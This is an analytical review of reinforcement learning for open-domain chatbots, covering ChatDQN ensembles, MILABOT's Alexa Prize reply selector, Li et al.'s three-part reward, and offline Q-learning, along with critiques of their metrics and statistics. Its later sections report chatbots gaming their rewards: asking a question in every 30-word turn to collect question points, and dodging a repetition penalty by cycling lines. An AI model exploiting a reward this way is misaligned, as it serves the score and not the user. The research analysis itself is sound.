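The penalty rests on the assumption that a randomly drawn reply makes no sense in context, which is often true but not always. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the penalty with a sample conversation that includes an exception. One speaker has just watched a horror movie. The recorded partner's reply, "i rather read, i have read about 20 books this year", earns +1. The randomly drawn reply, "do you have any hobbies?", earns −1, though it is at least as good a thing to say to a stranger. The reward penalises a randomly drawn reply even when it is as good as the recorded one,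 or better.

There is a simple relation between this reward and accuracy. If a dialogue has $T$ turns and the agent finds the human's reply in a share $p$ of them, it gains $pT$ points and loses $(1-p)T$, so

$$R = pT - (1-p)T = T(2p - 1).$$

The share $p$ is a standard measure for choosing replies, known as Recall@1 or hits@1, and Zhang and colleagues had already proposed it for this dataset, also with 19 random wrong answers. The results on the 999 test dialogues follow the formula closely when $T$ is 7.78, the reward of the human replies:

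| Responder | Recall@1 | Reported reward | $7.78\,(2p-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human replies | 1.000 | 7.78 | 7.78 |
| Ensemble of 100 agents | 0.317 | −2.89 | −2.85 |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 0.132 | −5.70 | −5.73 |
| Single agent | 0.083 | −6.48 | −6.49 |
| Random choice | 0.046 | −7.06 | −7.06 |

(The sequence-to-sequence model is a network trained to write replies word by word from the same conversations. Here it only had to choose among the same candidates as the others.)

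The reward column therefore adds almost nothing to the accuracy column as evidence that the ensemble converses better. In a typical conversation of nearly eight turns, the ensemble found the human's reply two or three times, the sequence-to-sequence model once, and the single agent less than once. Over 7,801 turns, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

### Nothing to plan for

Persona-Chat's conversations are recorded, so the partner can't react to the agent's choice as the user who wanted to talk about politics could. The partner's next line and the next correct answer are the same whichever candidate the agent picks. The return from later turns therefore hardly varies between candidates, and the best choice is the one with the highest immediate reward.

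The one small exception is that the agent's own replies go into the conversation history, so a wrong choice now may make the right one harder to recognise later. But this effect has nothing to do with how a partner would respond.

This leaves a classification problem in which the agent must find the human's reply among 20. The team nevertheless used a discount factor of 0.99, so each training target included the rewards of all the remaining turns. Those rewards are nearly irrelevant to the current choice, and their random variation makes the useful signal harder to learn. This may partly explain why the single agent did so badly.

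### The network that picks the agent

The ensemble's combination rule depends on a predictor of dialogue reward that the group had built earlier. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* describes how the predictor was trained. The method makes $T+1$ versions of each real conversation with $T$ turns, replacing the second speaker's first $n$ replies with random ones, for $n$ from 0 to $T$. Each version gets the score $T - 2n$, so an eight-turn conversation yields nine examples, with scores of 8, 6, 4 and so on down to −8. A small recurrent network learns to predict the score from the sentences. The whole dataset yields 149,308 training examples and 8,704 test examples.

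The group varied how much of the conversation the network received, from one sentence to 50, and trained it ten times at each length. The predictions correlated only weakly with the true scores when the network received one or three sentences. They correlated strongly with ten or more, and 25 worked best. The group concluded that conversational agents in general should use long histories.

The way the examples were built suggests a narrower reading. The score counts random replies over the entire conversation, which averages about 15 sentences, so a network with a three-sentence window doesn't receive most of what it has to count. The random replies in these examples also always come before the real ones, whereas an actual chatbot makes mistakes throughout. The predictor was therefore working on an unfamiliar pattern of errors when it scored the hundred agents.

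The predictor must still have worked reasonably well for the ensemble to reach 32%. It is harder to tell how much the agents contributed. If they had learned nothing and each picked one of the 20 candidates at random, at least one of the hundred would pick the human's reply in 99.4% of turns ($1 - 0.95^{100}$). If the predictor chooses an agent at each turn, the result could then depend on the predictor's skill alone.

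Cuayáhuitl and colleagues describe choosing an agent at each turn, but elsewhere in the paper the agent with the highest prediction is used for a whole dialogue. On the second reading, random agents would still do surprisingly well. Over eight turns, a random agent picks 0.4 human replies on average, but the luckiest of a hundred picks about 2.5. A perfect predictor would always choose the luckiest agent and so score about 31%, close to the ensemble's actual 31.7%. The match is partly a coincidence, since the real predictor made errors and the real agents had learned something. Still, selection alone could produce a result of this size from agents with no skill.

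Letting the predictor score the 20 candidates directly, with no agents involved, would have largely settled this, but the results table has no such run. It also has no run with a hundred agents trained on random shares of the data, which would show whether grouping similar conversations mattered.

### A weak opponent

The paper's main comparison is between a hundred networks with a total of 253 million weights and one network with 2.53 million. The hundred networks also had more training in total. The paper gives run lengths of 100,000 and 500,000 steps, where a step is one turn of conversation, but doesn't specify which agents had which. Even if the single agent had the longer run and the members the shorter one, the members together trained for 20 times as many steps. In that case, a typical member would have gone through its own conversations about 76 times, while the single agent would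 have gone through the full set fewer than four times.

The learning curves suggest that the single agent never learned even its training conversations well. Its average reward levelled off near −5.5, which corresponds to finding the human's reply about 13% of the time. The ensemble's members, each on its own group of conversations, reached about −1, or 43%.

The 2019 paper on clustered actions, a smaller precursor with 20 groups of conversations, only three candidates per turn and no predictor, makes the same weakness easier to see. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues there trained one agent per group and one on everything, and did so twice, with sentence vectors of 100 and 300 numbers. Converting the rewards for the 100-number version into accuracy gives approximately:

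| Agent | Own training dialogues | Unseen dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one group (average of 20) | 74% | 41% |
| Trained on all the dialogues | 41% | 37% |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% |

Each of the 40 agents trained on a single group of dialogues beat the agent trained on the full dataset, with either vector size, on dialogues that none of them had seen. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the full dataset and recommends training chatbots on groups of related dialogues.

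Specialisation is an unlikely explanation, however. The paper gives the same upper and lower bounds for all the agents, so each was apparently tested on the whole test set, most of which lay outside its own group. A specialist in one kind of conversation has no obvious advantage there. But every agent trained for 50,000 steps, and the full training set has over 131,000 turns, so the agent trained on everything saw less than half of its data, while each ensemble member went through its own share seven or eight times. The agent trained on everything also scored only 41% on the training dialogues, where guessing gives 33%, so it had learned little that it could apply to new conversations.

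The specialists did well on familiar conversations but lost most of that advantage on new ones, and Cuayáhuitl and colleagues report a "striking performance gap" for the hundred agents too. They note that only 720 of the 15,586 test sentences also occur in the training set, and suggest that a larger dataset is needed. They leave open whether a few thousand conversations are enough for a reasonable chatbot.

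On the measure they used, other single models had a better answer. *Partner Matters!* lists the following results for choosing the human's reply out of 20 on Persona-Chat without the character sketches. The ensemble's result is added for comparison:

| Model | Human's reply chosen |
|---|---|
| Matching by shared words | 21.4% |
| ChatDQN ensemble | 31.7% |
| Starspace | 31.8% |
| Key-value memory network | 34.9% |
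| Hierarchical recurrent encoder | 42.7% |
| Interactive Matching Network | 63.8% |
| BERT | 70.7% |

The comparison is approximate, because *Partner Matters!* used the dataset's official test set and a different draw of wrong answers. It also kept the best of four runs for the last three models. Still, the ensemble of a hundred only matched Starspace, one of Zhang and colleagues' simple baselines from the year before. Starspace adds up word vectors for the conversation and for each candidate reply, and it learns vectors that bring the conversation closer to the real reply than to randomly drawn ones. It learns from the same information that ChatDQN's reward provides, but without reinforcement learning.

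BERT had earlier training on a large amount of other text, but the Interactive Matching Network started with only pretrained word vectors and still got twice the ensemble's accuracy from the same conversations. A shortage of data therefore can't be the main reason ChatDQN did poorly on new dialogues. The coarse actions, the averaging of word vectors and the noisy training targets are more likely causes, since the better models compare the actual words of each candidate with the conversation.

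So the hundred agents clearly beat one badly trained agent, but the published results give little reason to expect that they would beat one well-trained agent as large as all of them combined.

### What the judges rated

Finding the recorded reply accurately is an odd goal for a chatbot, so the team also had people rate the chatbots' dialogues. Fifteen judges each read 500 dialogues, in which each of the five responders in the results table had filled in the chatbot's side of the same 100 test conversations. The judges gave each dialogue three ratings from 1 to 5, for how far they agreed that it was fluent, engaging and consistent, for a total of 22,500 ratings.

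The responders ranked in the same order by rating as by reward, with the human replies first, then the ensemble, the sequence-to-sequence model, the single agent and random choice. The ensemble's lead over the sequence-to-sequence model was statistically significant on all three questions, though less clearly on fluency ($p = 0.03$) than on the other two ($p < 0.01$). This is evidence that optimising the reward better produced conversations that readers preferred.

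Cuayáhuitl and colleagues found that dialogue rewards correlated with the judges' average ratings at 0.90 to 0.91 on each question, and they cite this as support for using the reward to train open-ended chatbots. They contrast it with the moderate correlation that Serban's group had reported for a reward learned from human ratings. But that group's model had to score individual replies, and human opinions of those vary much more than the average of 15 people's ratings of a whole dialogue.

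The figure also depends heavily on which dialogues it includes. The judges rated all five responders, but the paper gives only one correlation per question, so the calculation most likely pools the responders. If so, it includes both genuine human conversations, with rewards near 8, and conversations full of random remarks, with rewards near −7, which almost any reader can tell apart.

A correlation this high can arise even if judges can't tell the chatbots apart. Suppose judges gave every genuine human conversation a 4 and every other conversation a 2, whether a chatbot or random choice produced it. Their ratings would correlate with the reward at 0.97 across the five responders' averages, and at about 0.92 across the 500 individual dialogues if the chatbots' correct choices fall at random. The real judges did distinguish between the chatbots, as the significance tests show, but the pooled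 correlation of 0.9 would hardly have been lower if they hadn't.

A pooled figure like this supports the claim that the reward detects incoherence, but not that it can tell a good conversation from a merely coherent one. For genuine human conversations it can't, because every reply earns +1 and the dialogue's reward is just its number of turns. A dull exchange of eight turns therefore outscores a delightful one of six. To test the reward properly, the team would have had to correlate it with ratings within each responder's dialogues, or collect several sensible replies to the same message and check whether the reward ranked them as people do. The reward would fail the second test by design, because it gives all but one of the replies the same score.

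The three questions were also probably less distinct than they look. People had written every candidate sentence, so no responder could produce a badly formed sentence of its own. If the judges still found some responders less fluent than others, they were presumably reacting to how badly the sentences fitted together. That would also explain why the correlations for fluency, engagingness and consistency were almost equal.

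### With a real person in the conversation

The judges read finished transcripts, and nobody in the study talked to the chatbot. The human speaker's lines were fixed in advance, and they often fail to respond to what the chatbot has just said. In one sample from the rating form, the human speaker, who is expecting twins, asks whether these will be the other's first children, and the chatbot's reply about stepchildren who "are a pain" happens to fit. A few lines later the chatbot asks whether she will drive to campus or live on it, and she answers "that is great" and asks whether it eats meat.

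Two parts of the design would need to change for a live user. In the test, each of the hundred agents keeps its own version of the conversation, containing the replies it would have given. This works only because the partner's lines are the same in every version. A live user would answer only the reply that was sent, so the user's answers would make less and less sense in the other 99 agents' versions. All the agents would have to share a single history, and the predictor could then compare only their proposals for the next reply.

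The other difficulty is that every list of 20 candidates in the experiment contains the right answer, because the program puts it there. A new conversation has no recorded answer to include, so every candidate would be wrong by the reward's definition. The agents could still rank sentences from the training data by cluster, or choose among replies written by another model, but the experiment did not test either approach.

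Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the hundred-agent result. Google researchers later took up the more general problem of Q-learning with a list of replies that changes from turn to turn. *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that also learned from stored conversations, collected from crowdworkers, and represented the state of the conversation with a much stronger language model. The team tested it on real users of the Google Assistant, where it substantially outperformed a supervised model on several measures. Unlike the recorded speakers in Persona-Chat, those users could change the subject, lose interest or leave because of what the chatbot had just said.

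## A reply selector trained on Alexa users' ratings

ChatDQN's hundred agents were rewarded for matching recorded replies and never talked with people. Thousands of people used MILABOT, the University of Montreal's system for selecting replies, through Amazon's Echo speakers, and many rated the conversation at the end. In the summer of 2017, the Montreal team used those ratings to compare several ways of training the system.

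The users came through the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams that Amazon launched in 2016. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) explains that users who asked to chat were connected at random and anonymously to one of the competing chatbots. *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) reports that they were then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" Users answered with a number from 1 to 5 or left without giving a rating. The contest's grand challenge was to keep people in coherent conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4.

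This proxy reward measures whether users want to talk to the chatbot again, so a chatbot can earn five stars with made-up trivia if the user enjoys it.

### Twenty-two models and one selector

In MILABOT, reinforcement learning trains only the selector and leaves the 22 member chatbots unchanged. Alicebot fills in templates, and Elizabot, based on the 1960s program ELIZA, turns the user's statements into questions. Evibot passes factual questions to an Amazon question-answering service. Several neural networks retrieve replies from Reddit threads, film subtitles or reader comments on newspaper articles. Initiatorbot asks one of 40 opening questions, and another member has 35 all-purpose lines for when nothing else fits.

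The proposals vary widely in quality. For a user with two rabbits, they included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", the fact that male rabbits are called bucks, and "bye doggie".

Some replies bypass the selector. If the user asks for the chatbot's name, for example, a member marks its answer as a priority reply and the program sends it at once. Otherwise a neural network scores every candidate and the program sends the one with the highest score. The network's input is 1,458 features, such as the candidate's average word vector, the member that wrote it, and whether it shares words with the user's last message. The team ruled out larger networks because scoring had to take less than 150 milliseconds.

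### Five ways to train the selector

The simplest policy learned from 199,678 grades given by crowdworkers, who read the last few lines of a conversation with four candidate replies and graded each reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). Its network learned to predict these grades, and the policy sends the reply with the highest expected grade. It therefore maximises how highly someone outside the conversation would rate a single reply.

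*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* reports that crowdworkers often overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but harmful when repeated. Because a grade for a single turn doesn't capture repetition, the team corrected the grades by hand. They lowered every 5 to a 4 for the four ensemble members most prone to such replies, and took one grade off any reply that contained only very common words. On test data, about 46% of the replies this policy chose were still poor or very poor, partly because the members often produced nothing better.

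The other four policies started from this network. The team fine-tuned one of them with a reward model that predicts the user's final star rating from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. The reward model is a linear formula with 23 features. The team fitted five versions of it to overlapping parts of 3,255 rated dialogues and averaged them, so MILABOT contains a small ensemble of reward models as well as its ensemble of reply writers.

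The predictions were poor. Their rank correlation with the real ratings was 0.19, and their mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average rating. The team blamed the small dataset and the many other things that affect a rating, such as speech recognition errors, the user's mood, or a single misunderstanding at the end of a good conversation.

The form of the reward model was probably a problem too. Fourteen of the 23 features describe only the conversation so far, such as its length or the sentiment of the user's last message. Because the formula is linear, these features add the same amount to every candidate's score and can't affect which one scores highest. The candidates differ only in their predicted crowd grades, their length, whether they are generic and whether they have priority. Much of what the selector learned from this reward was therefore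 how well the conversation was already going.

A third policy, off-policy REINFORCE, used the ratings directly. It applies policy-gradient training to more than five thousand rated dialogues that the team recorded between June 30 and July 24, 2017. "Off-policy" means that a different policy, here an earlier version of the selector, chose the recorded replies. Each reply therefore gets an importance weight,

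$$c_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the dialogue so far and $a_t$ the reply. A reply that the old policy sent with probability 0.2 and the new one would send with probability 0.4 counts double. Strictly, the weight should be the product of these ratios for all the turns up to that point, but such products vary wildly, so the team kept only the current turn's ratio and accepted some bias. The update is

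$$\Delta\theta \propto c_t\, r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the user's next message is negative,} \\ R/T & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the star rating and $T$ the number of turns. A four-star conversation of ten turns gives each reply 0.4, except those that annoyed the user. The sentiment rule is a crude answer to the credit assignment problem, as it takes credit away from replies that visibly failed.

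The fourth policy used the same update but replaced $R/T$ with the learned reward's prediction. That prediction mostly reflects the state of the conversation, so a bland reply could get a high reward just because the conversation was going well.

The team also used the importance weights to estimate, from the recordings alone, how each policy would fare with users. The estimate sums each recorded turn's reward times its weight. REINFORCE scored highest, at 2.45, and the crowd-label policy fine-tuned on the learned reward scored lowest, at 0.94, which is below the lowest rating a user can give. The same method estimates a policy's dialogue length if every turn gets a reward of 1. Dividing the estimated score by the estimated length gives between 0.24 and 0.26 for all five policies, so the two estimates contain nearly the same information. Both are large when a policy gives high probability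 to the replies the old system sent. The team warned that the estimate was biased but still used it to choose REINFORCE's settings, which may have favoured versions that imitated the old system.

The last policy, Q-learning, practised in a simulated conversation, which works as follows:

1. The simulator describes the user's last message by its type (one of ten, such as a greeting or a personal question), its sentiment and whether it is generic. This gives 60 possible states.
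2. It draws a real recorded conversation whose last message fits that description.
3. The policy chooses a reply from the candidates.
4. The reward is the crowd grade that the first policy's network predicts for this reply, on a scale from −2 to +2.
5. Three small networks predict the state of the user's next message, and the cycle starts again with another recorded conversation.

The networks in the last step learned from about 500,000 real exchanges. They reduced the uncertainty about the next state only from the equivalent of 24 equally likely options to about 20, so they gave the policy little information for planning ahead. The states don't include a topic, so a simulated conversation can jump from rabbits to elections between turns. This reward doesn't use users' star ratings.

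Q-learning scored about the same as the crowd-label policy it started from on the measures it was trained on. Its average simulated return was −6.54, compared with −6.46 for the crowd-label policy, and its replies received an average crowd grade of 2.64, compared with 2.63. But it chose different kinds of reply. Where the crowd-label policy would have sent a stock line from Alicebot, Q-learning often sent a fun fact, an opening question or a newspaper reader's comment. Serban and colleagues call this a risk-tolerant strategy and suggest that the simulation let the policy learn how to recover when a risky reply fails. REINFORCE strongly favored Alicebot, a strategy they describe as risk-averse.

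### Three tests in one summer

The team compared the policies in A/B tests with Alexa users and discarded ratings from people who had already rated MILABOT. The baseline was a heuristic that sends Evibot's answer if there is one and otherwise sends Alicebot's. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, and length counts utterances by both the user and the bot.

| Test (2017) | Policy | User score | Length | Negative user messages |
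|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 – Aug 6 | Heuristic | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 ± 6.0 | 5.6% |
| | Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 ± 8.1 | 8.1% |
| | Crowd labels, then learned reward | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 ± 5.1 | 6.5% |
| | REINFORCE | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 ± 7.2 | 6.3% |
| | REINFORCE with learned reward | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 ± 11.6 | 6.9% |
| | Q-learning | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 ± 4.6 | 5.4% |
| Aug 6 – 15 | REINFORCE | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 34.5 ± 3.8 | 8.0% |
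| | Q-learning | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 31.8 ± 3.7 | 7.6% |
| Aug 15 – 21 | REINFORCE | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 30.9 ± 5.0 | 7.4% |
| | Q-learning | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 33.7 ± 5.8 | 6.7% |

In the first test, with about two hundred ratings per policy, Q-learning scored significantly higher than each of the other policies. But the team used a one-tailed test and did not correct for making five comparisons. With a two-tailed test, Q-learning's lead over the heuristic would fall just short of significance.

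REINFORCE scored higher in the second test, which had about six hundred ratings per policy, and the third, with about three hundred per policy, found almost no difference. Averaging the three results, weighted by precision, puts Q-learning 0.01 stars behind REINFORCE, with a 95% interval of about ±0.13 stars, so neither policy was clearly better over the summer.

The results vary between the tests slightly more than chance would usually produce ($p \approx 0.04$), so something may have changed in August. The team attributes the variation to a change in the audience. The American school year was starting, so fewer children were probably talking to the chatbot. More users had also tried rival chatbots and come to expect games or particular topics. Adults with higher expectations might be less forgiving of Q-learning's risky replies.

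This explanation only partly fits the results. A stricter audience should have lowered both policies' scores, but REINFORCE gained 0.20 stars between the first two tests. Q-learning's score then recovered in the third, when even fewer children should have been using the chatbot. The team had also modified Initiatorbot and the profanity filter just before the second test, and Q-learning relied on Initiatorbot more than the other policies did. The data aren't enough to separate these causes. Whatever the cause, scores from different weeks are hard to compare, and a selector trained on July's ratings may not suit the people who talk to it in late August.

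The crowdworkers' grades predicted users' ratings poorly. The policy trained on those grades clearly beat the heuristic on the crowdworkers' scale, by 2.63 to 2.25. But users rated the policy 2.80 and the heuristic 2.86, and the confidence intervals are consistent with a gain of at most about a quarter of a star. The two policies that used the learned reward, rated 2.74 and 2.84, didn't beat the heuristic either.

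Serban and colleagues conclude that their experiments demonstrate the advantages of the ensemble approach. The evidence is weak, since the heuristic uses two of the ensemble's 22 members and only one of the five trained policies beat it. MILABOT's best score, 3.15, was above the contest's semi-final average of 2.92 but below the finalists' average of 3.31.

### Topics, personalities and small differences

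MILABOT's ratings depended partly on factors that had little to do with the selector. For its two best policies, conversations in which Initiatorbot asked about animals, films or food averaged 3.17 stars, compared with 2.91 when it asked about news or politics. The ensemble had several members devoted to news and politics, so the team suspected that the audience was the reason, since many users in the transcripts appeared to be children or teenagers. A selector that maximised these ratings would learn to steer all users towards topics such as animals.

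The team behind Athena, a later contestant, tuned its choice of topics to the contest's two criteria, user ratings and conversation length. *Athena 2.0* (2021) describes a score that multiplies each rated conversation's number of utterances by its rating and adds up the results for each topic. The new topic selection raised the average rating from 3.85 to 4.02 and the length from 35.1 to 38.1. Both gains were statistically significant, but they don't show whether users found the topics more worthwhile.

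Ratings also vary with users' personalities. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Sounding Board*, analysed a month of conversations with the chatbot that won the 2017 contest. The chatbot gave users a short personality quiz, and those who were extraverted, agreeable and open-minded gave higher ratings. The correlation for extraversion was 0.20 after allowing for conversation length, although answers given casually to a speaker are a rough measure of personality. Only 43% of users rated their conversations. Their average rating was 3.65, whereas the contest's judges gave the chatbot an average of 3.17. MILABOT's developers thought that people who leave without rating are probably less satisfied, which would make users' average ratings too high.

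Changes to the chatbot itself usually had much smaller effects. *Alquist 2.0* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2020) describes a test from the 2018 contest of how much small talk should open a conversation. One version asked about the user's name, day and hobbies, and the other added five subjects, including family, work and pets. The team expected the longer opening to produce longer conversations. After about 900 rated dialogues with each version, the short opening scored 3.03 and the long one 3.01, and both averaged 13.1 turns. The median duration differed by one second.

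Alquist's other tests gave similarly close results. The rating went from 3.49 to 3.53 when the bot repeated part of the user's message back to them, and from 3.47 to 3.42 when it was allowed three pieces of trivia in a row instead of one. Pichl and colleagues treat both as real effects. But individual ratings vary so widely (their standard deviation on Sounding Board was 1.4) that a test needs about 19,000 rated conversations per version to detect a difference of 0.04 reliably. The test of repeating the user's message had about 3,700. Alquist's overall rating also rose from about 3.0 in early July to about 3.5 in mid-October, far more than any of the tested features could account for.

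Star ratings are better for comparing whole chatbots than for judging single conversations. Amazon's account of the first contest, *Conversational AI* (2018), reports a correlation of 0.93 between users' and judges' rankings of the competing chatbots. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes most of the scatter. For single conversations, Amazon's model for predicting ratings reached a correlation of only 0.35, even with 60,000 rated examples. Experts and users also don't always agree about a conversation. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), an experienced researcher's judgements of 100 Alexa Prize dialogues differed so much from the users' ratings that the results did not show convincingly which qualities mattered.

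*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) proposes judging which of two dialogues is better instead of relying on individual users' ratings. The model filters out confusing ratings during training, and it picked the better dialogue 89.2% of the time. This deals with users who apply the scale differently, but the model still learns from what users liked.

### Ratings and conversation length

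In MILABOT's first test, REINFORCE had the longest dialogues, but Q-learning had the best ratings even though its dialogues were about seven utterances shorter. That difference in length could be due to chance, and in the other two tests the policy with the higher rating also had the longer dialogues. The tests therefore don't show that length and ratings usually rank policies differently.

Serban and colleagues take the long dialogues as a sign that users found the chatbot engaging. Counting one utterance from each side as a turn, REINFORCE averaged almost 19 turns in the first test, compared with 11 for all teams in the semi-finals. (Some copies of the paper seem to give 11.8, but the 8 is a footnote mark.) However, the heuristic reached nearly 16 turns without any training, mostly with Alicebot's templates, so learning can't be the main reason for MILABOT's long conversations. Serban's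 team also suspected that some of REINFORCE's longer dialogues came from frustrated users who repeated themselves, hoping for a better answer.

Longer conversations didn't consistently get better ratings either. Under all six policies, dialogues of fewer than ten utterances scored higher than those of 10 to 19, although each figure is based on only 30 to 70 ratings. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), an account of a later contestant, suggests that users may become dissatisfied when a chatbot with limited content has nothing new to offer.

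Across Sounding Board's conversations, the correlation between length and rating was 0.14. Fang and colleagues then compared high-rated and low-rated conversations of 36 to 50 turns. Users were engaged in 62.5% of the topics in the high-rated conversations and 28.6% in the low-rated ones. A conversation can thus run long while the bot is still looking for a topic that interests the user.

Length has a practical advantage as a training signal because it is available for every conversation. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, used it to train the reply selector of Alana, another ensemble chatbot in the 2017 contest. Fewer than half of the conversations in their data had a rating, and the correlation between rating and length was only 0.11. They trained one selector to prefer replies from highly rated dialogues and another to prefer replies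 from long ones. They then tested whether each selector could tell a reply that a user had answered with something like "that was interesting" from a reply drawn at random.

With equal amounts of data, the selector trained on ratings was right 84.7% of the time and the one trained on conversation length 82.4%. With more unrated dialogues, the length-trained selector reached 87%. Shalyminov and colleagues conclude that developers no longer need expensive ratings. But the wrong answers were random replies, as in ChatDQN's training, so this test too mostly measures whether a selector can recognise a reply that fits. It can't show whether a selector trained on length would prolong conversations in ways users dislike. The team acknowledges that misunderstandings and corrections can make a conversation long without making it engaging. They removed the longest dialogues from the training data because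 some contained users who kept repeating themselves.

A live comparison of two simpler selectors for Alana suggests that accuracy on the test with random replies may predict user ratings poorly. On that test, a hand-written selector scored 47.8%, no better than chance, while a linear one trained on ratings scored 77.3%. When the team had tried versions of both with Alexa users during the semi-finals, the hand-written selector earned 3.26 stars and the trained one 3.28, according to *An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (2017). That trial had only 191 dialogues for the first and 272 for the second, so it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a star.

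## Chatbots rewarded for users' reactions

Alexa users gave at most one rating per conversation, and many gave none, but a reward computed from the text is available after every reply. The designer can score the chatbot's own words, or score the user's answer by its mood, length or laughter.

### Three formulas for a good reply

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* addressed two faults common in chatbots of 2016. Networks trained to imitate film subtitles answered almost anything with "I don't know", and two copies talking to each other could get stuck repeating "See you later". Jiwei Li's team designed a three-part reward to fix both faults.

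The first part is ease of answering. The team listed eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea", and rewarded a reply $a$ if an imitation-trained network gave those answers a low probability of coming next:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a),$$

where $S$ is the list and $N_s$ the number of words in the dull answer $s$. The second part, information flow, penalises a speaker for repeating itself. It compares the vectors $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ that the network computes for two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

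$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1}).$$

Two nearly identical turns with a cosine of 0.9 earn 0.11, and two turns with a cosine of 0.1 earn 2.3. The third part, coherence, is

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q, p) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the last two turns. The first term is high when the reply is likely after those turns. The second is high when a network running backwards could guess $q$ from the reply, which counts against lines that would fit after anything. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

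This reward includes a prediction of a person's reaction, $r_1$, but no actual reactions. In training, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for up to five turns and tried five candidate replies at each turn. The policy started from a model already tuned for coherence alone, which the team also used as the main comparison.

| | Imitation only | Coherence reward | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
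| Turns before a simulated conversation failed | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct word pairs, relative to words generated | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

The first row is weak evidence because a conversation counted as failed once a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or repeated more than 80% of its previous turn, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ penalise almost exactly these things. The human judgements are more informative. Judges who compared single replies preferred the fully trained model 40% of the time and the coherence model 36%, a difference that could be chance. When they compared whole five-turn conversations, they preferred the fully trained model 72% to 12%. But each conversation was between two copies of a program, so the judges could only say which read better.

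The fully trained model was also worse than the coherence model at reproducing the words a person had used next (1.28 against 1.44 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap). Under ChatDQN's reward for picking the human's reply, the coherence model would have ranked higher, but the judges ranked the fully trained model higher.

A reply can earn this reward without answering the user's question. In one example from the paper, the trained model is asked "What's your full name?" and answers "What's yours?", which is on topic and easy to respond to but doesn't give a name. Li's team noticed that the model tended to end its turns with a question. They also found a loop in which the two copies endlessly asked each other's name and age. Each speaker cycled through three lines, so its consecutive turns always differed and $r_2$ didn't penalise them. The model also sometimes drifted to less relevant topics,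 which the team attributed to a trade-off in the reward between relevance and avoiding repetition. They concluded that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation ideal, and that the reward should ideally come from people.

### Why recorded chats mislead Q-learning

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) based rewards on people's replies. They put more than 40 chatbots online, recorded 14,232 exchanges, and trained new chatbots on the recordings. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the work with 45,179 exchanges. Training offline let them test a chatbot before releasing it and reuse the same recordings for any reward they thought of later.

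In these systems an action is a single word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The Q-learning target includes the value of the best next word, so the network must estimate values for thousands of words that nobody used at that point in the recordings. Those estimates are mostly guesses, and taking the maximum of so many biases the target severely upward. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest of 20,000 estimates exceeds the true value by about four standard deviations. Offline training never corrects this error, and each update passes it back to the estimates for earlier words.

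Plain Q-learning failed. One of the 2019 rewards gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark. The chatbot learned to ask a question in every turn and use all 30 words allowed, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" This reply earned reward without helping the user. The researchers observed this behavior and described it as exploiting the reward.

The first of the two remedies they tried is a KL penalty, applied word by word, for departing from the original language model. Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 0.1 and another 0.0001. At the penalty strength used in these papers, the policy would have to overvalue the second word by about 14 points to make it as likely as the first, so most errors in valuing unlikely words are harmless.

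The second remedy makes the value estimates pessimistic. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, so running the same network five times gives five slightly different estimates, and training uses the lowest. With normally distributed estimates, the lowest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. A well-documented word whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 loses 0.12 points, and an obscure one with a standard deviation of 2 loses 2.3. This is a cheap ensemble, because the developers train and store one network instead of five. (Developers can treat the scores of several reward models with the same caution.)

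People then chatted with the resulting bots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. The researchers did this with two starting models, the second of which had extra training in recognising sentiment and meaning.

| | First starting model | Second starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 18.6 |
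| Plain Q-learning | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| With dropout pessimism | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| With KL penalty | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| With KL penalty and a softened maximum | 11.3 | 14.7 |

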